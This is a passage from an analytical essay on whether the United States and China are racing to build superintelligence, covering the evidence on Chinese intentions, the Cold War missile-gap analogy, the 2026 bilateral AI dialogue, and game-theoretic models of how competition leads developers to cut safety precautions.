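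Some Chinese companies, however, say they want superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap towards it in 2025, and the company plans to invest over $53 billion. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, used this to argue against the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. The think tank argued that if America stopped alone, it would give China an enormous advantage.

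The roadmap is weaker evidence than it looks. Roussel and colleagues place it shortly after the call for a ban, but Wu gave his speech in September 2025 and the call came out in October, so he was not responding to it. Alibaba had announced the $53 billion in February, as three years of spending on cloud computing and AI in general. Alibaba also sells cloud computing, so it has commercial reasons to promise its customers great advances. Still, the Chinese state has a good deal of power over its large companies, and it has let this one name ASI as its goal.

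China's chip supply gives mixed evidence about whether it is racing. Chinese buyers have ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia processors they can get with a licence. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that Bessent thinks this is because China is trying to build its own chips, and that it is probably many years behind. A country racing to build ASI should want every good chip it can get, so turning them down suggests that China is planning for the long term. But a country that expected its rival to cut off its supply during a race would also want its own factories. And at least some Chinese companies wanted more computing power than they could get at home, since they rented chips in South-East Asia.

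Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to beat the United States to ASI, "at any rate in public". The qualification matters because a secret programme would leave few public traces.

### Who promotes the idea of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, goes further. He writes that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote him with approval and add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

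One of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors describes this lobbying in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. American technology companies have promoted the race in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay against safety regulation, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them the patronage of their own government and perhaps of others.

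But people with a financial interest in a claim can still be right. Showing that American companies spread the story explains why so many people in Washington believe it, but doesn't settle whether China is racing. Alibaba's roadmap counts slightly against the word "entirely". Chinese officials have also had less reason than American ones to talk about a race, because they do not need to persuade voters or a sceptical legislature to pay for AI. Their silence would therefore be compatible with China racing or not racing.

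Not everyone who promotes the race does so only for commercial gain. Alexandr Wang, who urged Trump in early 2025 to win the contest with China, also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. In November 2026, by then Meta's chief AI officer, he published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports. He may well have believed all along both that the United States should win and that humanity could lose control.

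Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about where the story comes from. The public evidence gives little support to the claim that the Chinese state is racing to ASI, but does not rule it out.

### The missile gap

Americans have overestimated a rival before. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, many feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Declassified American intelligence estimates show how wrong the fear was.

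| When the agencies made the estimate | Soviet force | Date it referred to |
|---|---|---|
| August 1958 | Up to 500 missiles | 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers | Mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers | The time of writing |
| Actual number | About 4 launchers | 1961 |

The missile gap favoured the United States, which had several dozen such missiles by late 1961. The largest estimates had come from the Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own. Rendall and colleagues have this pattern in mind when they compare today's technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information and stood to gain from exaggerating a foreign threat.

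The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also played a part by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He was bluffing to make a weak force look strong, and American hawks gladly quoted him. A Chinese company that boasts about superintelligence to attract customers could have a similar effect without intending it.

Satellite photographs ended the belief in a missile gap within about a year, because launch sites are large, slow to build and easy to recognise. Photographs could not settle a similar question about AI, so a false belief about China could last much longer.

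Intelligence agencies can also err in the other direction. Later in the 1960s, American agencies repeatedly underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would build. The missile gap is a good reason to ask for evidence that China is racing, but it doesn't prove that China isn't.

### How belief in a race can create one

The Kennedy administration learned in 1961 that the Soviet lead in missiles did not exist, but it still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Soviet leaders were now behind. They put shorter-range missiles in Cuba in 1962, partly to compensate, and by about 1970 they had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. They had other reasons for this build-up, including their humiliation over Cuba, but the American response to an imaginary lead helped produce a rival as well armed as the one Americans had feared.

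Some simple arithmetic shows how a similar mistake could happen with AI. Suppose American officials think there is a 30 per cent chance that China is racing, and have decided to race themselves if the figure passes 50 per cent. They cut off China's supply of advanced chips, and China starts a crash programme to make its own. The officials believe that a racing China would do this nine times out of ten, and that a China with no interest in racing would do it only three times out of ten. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, then gives:

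(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.27 / 0.48 ≈ 56 per cent

So the United States starts to race. But the officials have forgotten their own part in what happened. A country that has just lost its supplier has good reason to build chip factories whether or not it wants ASI. If China would react this way eight times out of ten even if it were not racing, the correct probability that it is racing is 0.27 / 0.83, or about 33 per cent, which is barely higher than before. Once the United States is racing, however, Chinese leaders who never cared about ASI have to worry about losing. If they start racing too, the officials in Washington will think they were right from the start.

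The probabilities are invented, but parts of the pattern are visible. Phenomenal World judged in 2025 that American chip restrictions were at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" in which harsher American controls push a cornered China to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly including Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to do so if the idea of a race takes hold.

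This argument would be weaker if China were already racing, because American restraint would not make it stop. A government too worried about provoking a race could also dismiss evidence of a real one. Export controls may be justified if they slow China enough to outweigh the alarm they cause. But a government that imposes them should expect its rival to react, and should not treat the reaction as new evidence of hostile intent.

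### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, while Xi was visiting Washington, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two official texts side by side. Both governments promise to exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits, to meet again in November, and to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue". The American name reflects Trump's vocabulary and does not mean that the talks are about ASI in particular.

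Bessent explained the purpose in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help with the mistakes described above, because each government would learn a little more about what its rival was building, though it would have to trust what it was told.

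Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The new American chip rule took effect the same day (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA notes that neither side put this in a written statement, and according to TechRadar neither has explained how anyone would check compliance. The promise is about weapons, so a country could keep it while racing to ASI.

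The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, because the technology might be "too super". His tone had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails in case they made America lose its lead. KJZZ reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. At the summit in Shenzhen, he had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

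Countries can hold talks and still be racing. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and went on building missiles for years. The dispute over chips has also continued during the current dialogue. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* suggests that Xi welcomed Trump warmly to try to stop further controls. If so, Beijing's immediate worry is losing access to American chips, which would matter to it with or without a race to superintelligence.

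## Why a state might race knowing the danger

A government may believe that an AI race could lead to war or loss of control and still join it, usually because of what it expects its rival to do. If China were going to build ASI whatever the United States did, American restraint would leave much of the danger in place and put the United States in second place. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when this reasoning holds.

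### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to a joint race. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it expects the other to race. Either game can end in a race that neither side wanted, but confidence that the rival will hold back makes restraint the better choice only in a trust dilemma.

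Katzke and Futerman argue that the choice to build ASI is a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with the scores below. The first number in each pair is the outcome's value to the United States, and the second is its value to China.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each country should therefore do whatever it expects the other to do.

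Katzke and Futerman's table reverses the two unequal outcomes, giving 2 to the country left behind and 0 to the country that races alone. This is probably a slip. With those numbers, restraint would be the best choice whatever the rival did, and there would be no dilemma. The version above follows their text, which says a state does better to race if its rival races.

The United States would not have to be sure of China. If *p* is the probability that China holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better when:

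10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 1/9

Compared with restraint, racing gains a country 1 if its rival also races and loses it 8 if its rival holds back. Restraint is therefore the better choice once the chance of Chinese restraint exceeds 1 / (1 + 8), or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman's case for cooperation relies on this threshold being low, but different payoffs can raise it a lot.

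| Payoffs | Required confidence that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| Katzke and Futerman's numbers | 11 per cent |
| Racing alone is worth 9 instead of 2 | 50 per cent |
| Being left behind is worth −20 instead of 0 | 72 per cent |
| Both of these changes | 95 per cent |
| Racing alone is worth 12 instead of 2 | No level is enough |

Katzke and Futerman say that the better joint restraint is compared with a joint race, the less confidence a country needs that its rival will hold back. That is true if nothing else changes. But a country also needs more confidence the worse it would be to be left behind, and people who favour racing fear that outcome most.

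Once racing alone is worth more than 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. With a value of 12, it looks like this:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **United States races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States and China each do better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 10 each.

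The disagreement about which game the states are playing is therefore largely about how good it would be to win alone. Katzke and Futerman place a low value on winning alone because a country that tries to win might be attacked on the way, lose control of its AI, or lose its democracy. They also assume that states mainly want to survive, so dominance offers them little that joint restraint would not. A government that wanted to dominate for its own sake, or that thought the dangers were small, would place a higher value on it.

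### When acceleration pays

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for RAND, derive the payoffs from a few assumptions instead of choosing them directly. Two countries decide at the same time whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate, which means giving less attention to risk. Exactly one of them gets there first, and each has an even chance if they choose the same pace. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does when:

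(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Here *A* is the value of getting AGI first, and *B* is the value of coming second. The probability that a country at the baseline pace will still come first if its rival accelerates is *x*, which is less than 0.5. The harm each country suffers if either accelerates is *c*, which covers dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers. The left side of the formula is what a country gains by accelerating. Its chance of coming first rises by 0.5 − *x*, and coming first is worth *A* − *B* more than coming second.

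Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.2. Accelerating then gains a country 0.3 × 80, or 24. If *c* is only 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each can expect 60 at the baseline pace, but a country that accelerates alone can expect 74 and leaves its rival with 26. If both accelerate, each can expect 50, which is 10 less than if neither had.

If *c* is 30, the countries are in a trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. If both hold back, each still gets 60, more than the 54 it would now get by accelerating alone. But if one country accelerates, the other gets 6 by holding back and 30 by joining the race.

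A country would need a lot of trust in its rival to hold back in this case. Accelerating gains it 24 whatever the rival does. The loss of 30 counts against accelerating only if the rival is holding back, because an accelerating rival would impose that loss on both countries anyway. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the rival is also holding back exceeds 24/30, or 80 per cent. Countries that distrust each other can still race even when the danger is large enough that they no longer face a prisoner's dilemma.

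A smaller prize for coming first would also help. If the country that came second could still get most of the benefits of AGI, so that *B* was 70, a country would gain only 9 by accelerating. Even a loss of 10 would then turn the game into a trust dilemma, although each country would need to be 90 per cent confident that the other would not accelerate.

The least convincing assumption in this model is that one accelerating country creates as much danger as two. Abraham and colleagues list it among the things that future work might change. Suppose the harm is 30 if one country accelerates and 60 if both do. A country that joined its rival's race would get 0, while one that stayed out would get 6, so a country would do better to hold back whatever its rival did. Joining a race makes much more sense if doing so adds no further danger.

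### When greater danger does not deter

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a race in which a catastrophe would harm both countries whichever of them deploys AGI. Because each country faces that harm whether or not it is the one to deploy, the harm cancels out of its decision. A greater danger therefore doesn't deter either country, and they deploy at the same point as before but with more to lose. The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which they deploy even though they expect to lose by it. In the model, a single planner deciding for both countries would always wait longer.

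An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies this idea to Washington and Beijing, arguing that both know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Nobody would normally build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but a government might if it thought the alternative was guaranteed defeat. The case for racing is weaker if the rival might hold back or fail to build AGI, because a country that stays out of the race then has a real chance of avoiding both defeat and catastrophe.

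Roussel and colleagues find more room for restraint in their 2026 model of a moratorium, or pause, on ASI. In their game, a state that races moves faster but accepts a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. A state that pauses might still win, and it would then win safely. The decision depends mainly on *C*, the cost of losing control of ASI, measured against the benefit of a safe victory, which counts as 1. It also depends on three other quantities:

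- *W* is the winner's advantage, and a value of 1 means that the loser gets nothing.
- Δ is the leader's advantage in capability.
- σ is the uncertainty about the technology, which makes the result of the race harder to predict.

For two evenly matched states, the formulas in their appendix give the following thresholds.

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (σ) | Pause if the rival pauses when *C* is above | Pause even if the rival races when *C* is above |
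|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the top row, both states race if a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they face a trust dilemma, and above 8.9 times, each would pause on its own. Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chance of winning.

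States can respond to danger in this model because their own choices affect it. If both race, the risk of catastrophe is 15 per cent. If one pauses, the risk falls to about 12 per cent on the top row, since the careful state may still win. Even this small reduction can be enough to make a state pause if the catastrophe is human extinction. In the RAND model, by contrast, a country cannot reduce the danger once its rival has accelerated.

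When one state is ahead, the two may choose different policies. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both follow the same policy, and *C* is 2. With the other values from the top row, the leader would pause even if its rival raced, but the rival would race even if the leader paused, because racing would be its best chance of catching up.

These results probably make a pause look too attractive. Roussel and colleagues assume that pausing removes all risk of catastrophe, but a country could pause for years and still not know how to control ASI. Their figure of 15 per cent comes from surveys in which researchers estimated the dangers of advanced AI in general, not how much a race would add to them.

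The decision to race depends on how dangerous governments believe ASI to be. Roussel and colleagues think this perceived danger is growing, citing scientists' warnings, opinion polls and the international AI safety summits that began in 2023. They also cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Public concern may be rising, but American policy has not moved steadily toward caution.

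### Games with more than one round

Countries decide every year how much to spend and how much care to take, and each can respond to what the other did before. Game theorists have long known that repetition can sustain cooperation even in a prisoner's dilemma, because the other player may punish cheating in later rounds.

But the game may end when someone builds AGI, so Abraham and colleagues add a version in which AGI has some chance of arriving in every round, and countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI until then. Suppose each country must choose one pace and keep to it, and accelerating would bring a net gain of 14 when AGI arrives, as in the prisoner's dilemma above. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, both will hold back only if two careful countries each earn about 1.6 more per round from ordinary AI than a country that accelerates alone. If the chance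 is 50 per cent, they must each earn 14 more.

This condition is hard to meet, because a country that accelerates alone might well earn more from its AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier if each country threatens to accelerate permanently as soon as the other does. When AGI is far away, the threat works as long as each country earns more per round when both are careful than when both race. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because a country that expects to win before its rival can retaliate has little reason to fear retaliation.

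Young (2025), in *Who's Driving?*, is more hopeful about repeated games. In Young's model, developers add to a common pool of knowledge, which becomes more useful as more of them take part. Cooperation lasts if the benefits of sharing are large enough, checking is affordable and cheats face serious penalties. The first condition is doubtful between rivals who think AGI could decide which of them dominates, since each would be giving the other the means to win. The argument also has a gap, because the proof relies on a theorem for games in which everyone can see what everyone else has done, while Young assumes that audits catch only 80 per cent of cheats.

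Repetition can also make cooperation harder. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for RAND, Root (2026) models the United States and China in a series of games. He starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but both countries choose to sabotage each other. He then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, each of which strengthens the incentive to compete. The prospects for cooperation improve only when he includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others.

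Root's results do not directly contradict those of Abraham and colleagues, because sabotage is an option only in Root's games. In both analyses, and in the model of Roussel and colleagues, cooperation becomes more likely when the shared dangers are large enough to matter to each country. *Strategic Preemption* is the exception, because in its model a country's own restraint does not reduce what it could lose.

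### A 10 per cent risk against a 20 per cent risk

Katzke and Futerman describe how a government might reason just before its scientists complete an ASI. In their example, American leaders believe they have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. They also believe that if they stop, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. If the leaders consider domination as bad as extinction, they will accept the 10 per cent risk to avoid the 20 per cent one.

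Katzke and Futerman discuss this choice, without recommending it, in reply to the political scientist Nathan Sears. Sears pointed out that no state can survive the end of humanity, so a state that cares about its own survival should care about threats to everyone. Katzke and Futerman agree, but argue that a government might still neglect such a threat if removing it would expose the country to a more likely one.

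The example is most persuasive for a country that is about to win, but a country deciding whether to start a race cannot assume that it will come first. Suppose that the United States has a 70 per cent chance of winning if it races, and that China wins otherwise. The chance of a disaster is then 37 per cent (7 per cent from losing control of an American ASI and 30 per cent from a Chinese victory), compared with 20 per cent if the United States holds back. Racing would be the safer choice only if the United States were at least 89 per cent sure of winning.

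The 20 per cent chance of a Chinese ASI may also depend on what the United States does. If China is partly reacting to the American project, that chance could fall if the United States stopped. If it fell to 8 per cent, stopping would be the safer choice. An agreement that restrained China might reduce it further. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly say that the wish to prevent a rival's dominance supports cooperation as much as it supports racing.

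But the effect could go the other way. China might see an American pause as its chance to get ahead, as the laggard does in one of Roussel and colleagues' scenarios. The 20 per cent would then be too low. A government therefore cannot settle the comparison of 10 with 20 per cent by looking only at its own chance of losing control.

### "Better dead than Red"

The comparison also assumes that domination by China would be as bad as human extinction. Suppose instead that losing control of ASI would be *k* times as bad as domination, and that China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If domination counts as a harm of 1, the expected harm is 0.1*k* from building ASI and 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.1*k*) from stopping. Stopping is better when *k* is greater than 2.25. So with the same original probabilities, a government that thought extinction only three times as bad as Chinese domination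 should stop.

Some people think extinction is far worse than any defeat. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The scientists went ahead because their calculations indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, but nobody can yet make a comparable calculation about ASI.

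Governments have not always agreed with Compton. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares the reasoning behind an AI race with the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that nuclear war was preferable to Communist rule. Officials who think this way might accept a considerable risk of losing control of AI if they believed the alternative was falling behind a rival.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) suggest in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* that military leaders might accept a 10 per cent chance of human extinction if they thought restraint meant a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. Leaders have run large risks before. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

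The Cold War shows that people can prefer shared ruin to defeat. But a willingness to fight a nuclear war could help prevent one by discouraging the other side from attacking. A country that races to ASI risks losing control of it even if its rival is deterred or gives up, because its willingness to take that risk does not make the AI safer.

Defeat can also be less final than it seems. Germany and Japan lost the Second World War completely, and both later became prosperous democracies. Communist rule in Eastern Europe collapsed in 1989. But *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that AI surveillance could support an "unshakable totalitarian regime". If so, defeat by a country with ASI might last much longer than any earlier conquest, and *k* would be smaller. It would probably still be greater than 2.25 for anyone who thinks a bad government leaves people some hope that extinction would remove.

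A more basic objection is that the gamble would endanger people in other countries. If the United States or China lost control of ASI, people in India and Brazil could die too, though neither country would have gained much from an American or Chinese victory. This does not stop a self-interested government from racing, but it means that racing can be rational for that government and still be indefensible.

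### How good verification has to be

States in a trust dilemma can avoid a race by showing each other that they are holding back. A public promise helps a little, because breaking it would damage a government's reputation, but Katzke and Futerman doubt that any promise can be strong enough when a state's survival is at stake. Verification, which means checking whether the other side is doing what it agreed to do, gives each side a reason to expect restraint without changing the payoffs.

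Inspectors would not have to catch every violation. Suppose that the American government thinks it equally likely that China is keeping or secretly breaking an agreement. Inspections catch 80 per cent of cheats, as Young assumes, and never accuse an honest country. If they find nothing, the probability that China is complying becomes:

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 83 per cent

This just passes the 80 per cent that restraint required in the RAND example where *c* was 30. If the inspections caught only half of all cheats, the result would be 67 per cent, and the United States would race. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, restraint requires only 11 per cent, so the government could hold back without any inspections, on its initial guess of 50 per cent. Whether verification is good enough therefore depends at least as much on the payoffs as on the share of cheats that inspectors catch.

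Trust alone would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, but verification could still help if the other side responded to cheating. For example, racing alone might be worth 12, keeping the agreement 10 and a joint race 1. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of cheats, and getting caught leads to a joint race, cheating is worth only 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 1, or 3.2, which is much less than 10. A detection rate of just over 18 per cent would be enough to deter it. If racing alone were worth 100, however, inspectors would need to catch about 91 per cent of cheats. They would also have to do so early enough for the other country to catch up.

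Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that such checks are possible. With current methods, an ASI project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, independent auditors and monitoring features built into chips could provide further evidence. No single method would have to be reliable if several were used together.

Inspections can reveal too much, though. Jane Vaynman and Andrew Coe argue that arms control is rare mainly because a state must reveal enough to prove compliance without exposing secrets that would make it easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman think this problem would seriously hinder efforts to control AI in general, because armies and companies use it so widely. They expect a ban on ASI alone to be easier, since nobody depends on ASI yet and a project to build it would look different from ordinary AI work.

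That may be too hopeful, because satellites can show that a data centre exists but not whether it is serving customers or training a more powerful model. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could spread training over many smaller sites or needed much less computing power. Young suggests that developers register the limits of each training run in advance and use cryptographic proofs to show that they kept within them, without revealing how their models work. But this would not expose a project that nobody had registered.

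Katzke and Futerman think states would need little enforcement once both understood how dangerous a race would be. But each government would have to believe that the other saw the dangers the same way. Inspectors who counted China's chips would still not know whether its leaders thought winning alone was worth 2 or 12.

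## How competition leads developers to take less care

A country that has decided to race still has to decide how careful to be. Testing a model for another three months, or keeping it off the internet until its developers understand it better, gives a rival time to get ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that building AGI is faster and easier for anyone who ignores its safety. In the RAND model in the previous section, each country had only two speeds to choose from. In other models, developers choose how much safety to give up, so these models can show what leads them to give up more.

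### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 therefore has a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

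Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. At an enmity of 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster, which is roughly the view behind the slogan "Better dead than Red".

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. The leader wants to be as careful as it can, but more care lowers its score. If it chooses a safety level of *s*, the laggard can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. The laggard would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − *d*, so overtaking is worth about that much. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard. It will therefore stay behind as long as:

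*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − *d*, which means *s* ≤ *d* / *e*

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the laggard would overtake it. It has no reason to be less careful, because it is already winning.

A lead of 0.2 means that the laggard could draw level by giving up a fifth of all the precautions it could possibly take. With that lead, the results are:

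| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80 per cent |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 60 per cent |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 20 per cent |
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0 |

Halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. The laggard never wins in this version of the race, but it is the reason the leader takes risks. At an enmity of 1, the laggard takes no precautions, so that it can overtake the leader as soon as the leader becomes more careful.

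These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody knows how to measure real leads or precautions on the model's scale. The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. But some precautions make a product better, because customers want AI that does what they ask, and competition gives a company no reason to drop those. The model applies to precautions that only slow a team down, such as further testing of a system that already seems to work.

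### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when teams' capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. If *μ* is 2, the largest possible gap in capability between teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. If *μ* is 10, capability matters far more than dropping precautions. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1.

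| *μ* | Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. The one exception in the table is when each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. This outweighs the closer competition only when skill matters a great deal.

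More information also tends to increase the risk. Teams that know everyone's capability cut corners whenever the top two are close, even if both are very good. Teams that know only their own capability cut corners when they are weak, so a careless winner is likely only if all the teams are weak, which happens less often. At lower enmity, more information can reduce the risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 1, the risk is 42 per cent if they know each other's capabilities and 56 per cent if each knows only its own.

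The safest case is the one in which teams don't know their own capability or anyone else's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which methods would work. AI companies now know much more. They publish their models' test scores, and outsiders rank the models within days. Companies can still keep their best models private, but their situation is now closer to the more dangerous cases in the table.

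Real teams also disagree about what is safe, which is another reason to worry about how many there are. If any one of them can release a dangerous system, the least cautious team decides for everyone. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse" and cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could have afforded to train a leading model, so the relevant number is much smaller than 72.

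### When luck can decide the race

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the highest score always wins. But research also depends on luck, and a weaker team sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, therefore give the team with the lower score a chance. If two countries' scores differ by *g*, the one with the higher score wins with probability:

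1 / (1 + exp(−*mg*))

The number *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. If one country's score is 0.2 higher, it wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 73 per cent when *m* is 5 and 88 per cent when *m* is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the country with the higher score becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

A more decisive race is usually more dangerous. If a slightly higher score almost guarantees victory, a country that takes an extra precaution may lose because of it. If the result is mostly luck, skipping precautions barely improves a country's chances, so both countries can be careful.

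Luck also changes the effect of information on safety. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' examples, with an enmity of 0.9, when *m* is above 6 it is more dangerous for two countries to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own, and a country with a score 0.2 higher wins at least 77 per cent of the time. When *m* is below 6, openness is safer. A country that knows it is far behind has little to gain by taking risks, whereas one that only suspects it is weak may take them. Two countries that know they are close still have a reason to cut corners, but that reason weakens quickly as luck matters more.

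Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. They blame secrecy for part of the American build-up during the supposed missile gap. The space race was more open. After the Soviet Union launched its satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the Americans hurried to catch up, failing in their first attempt in December and succeeding in January. These cases fit the model, but they show haste more clearly than carelessness. A country can work faster by spending more money or giving a project higher priority, without making it less safe.

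Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example of a race that became more decisive is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the British and Americans had a much better estimate. They became more secretive and spent far more, and Emery-Xu and colleagues think they also took more risks. But the United States had entered the war in December 1941, so enmity rose at about the same time as certainty, and it is hard to tell which made the Americans less careful.

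Contributors to Kreps and colleagues' volume on the AGI race disagree about whether a faster race is more dangerous. Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable, because rivals are most likely to miscalculate during the long period when they have to guess at each other's progress. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger, since fierce competition rewards companies and countries for neglecting safety and security. Emery-Xu and colleagues support Kreps on transparency, but only when luck matters a lot. They also suggest that states probably see a race as highly decisive when they expect rapid progress, and in their model openness does the most harm in highly decisive races. A fast, open race could therefore be the worst combination for accidents, even if it made war through miscalculation less likely.

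Both models initially assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. This describes AI poorly, because a system can do damage while its developers are still training or testing it, even if they never win the race. When Emery-Xu and colleagues allow the loser's choices to affect the danger too, both countries become less careful, because each country's precautions then remove only part of the risk but still slow the country down just as much.

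### When safer technology makes a race riskier

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that research to make AI safer can backfire when developers are racing. In their model, two countries gradually learn more about a dangerous technology. Each can wait, deploy a weaker version that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A country that waits long enough will master the technology and can then use it without risk, but its rival may win in the meantime.

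The countries' choices depend on how dangerous the most powerful version is. In one example, enmity is 0.3, one country is ahead, and the weaker version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster each time a country uses it.

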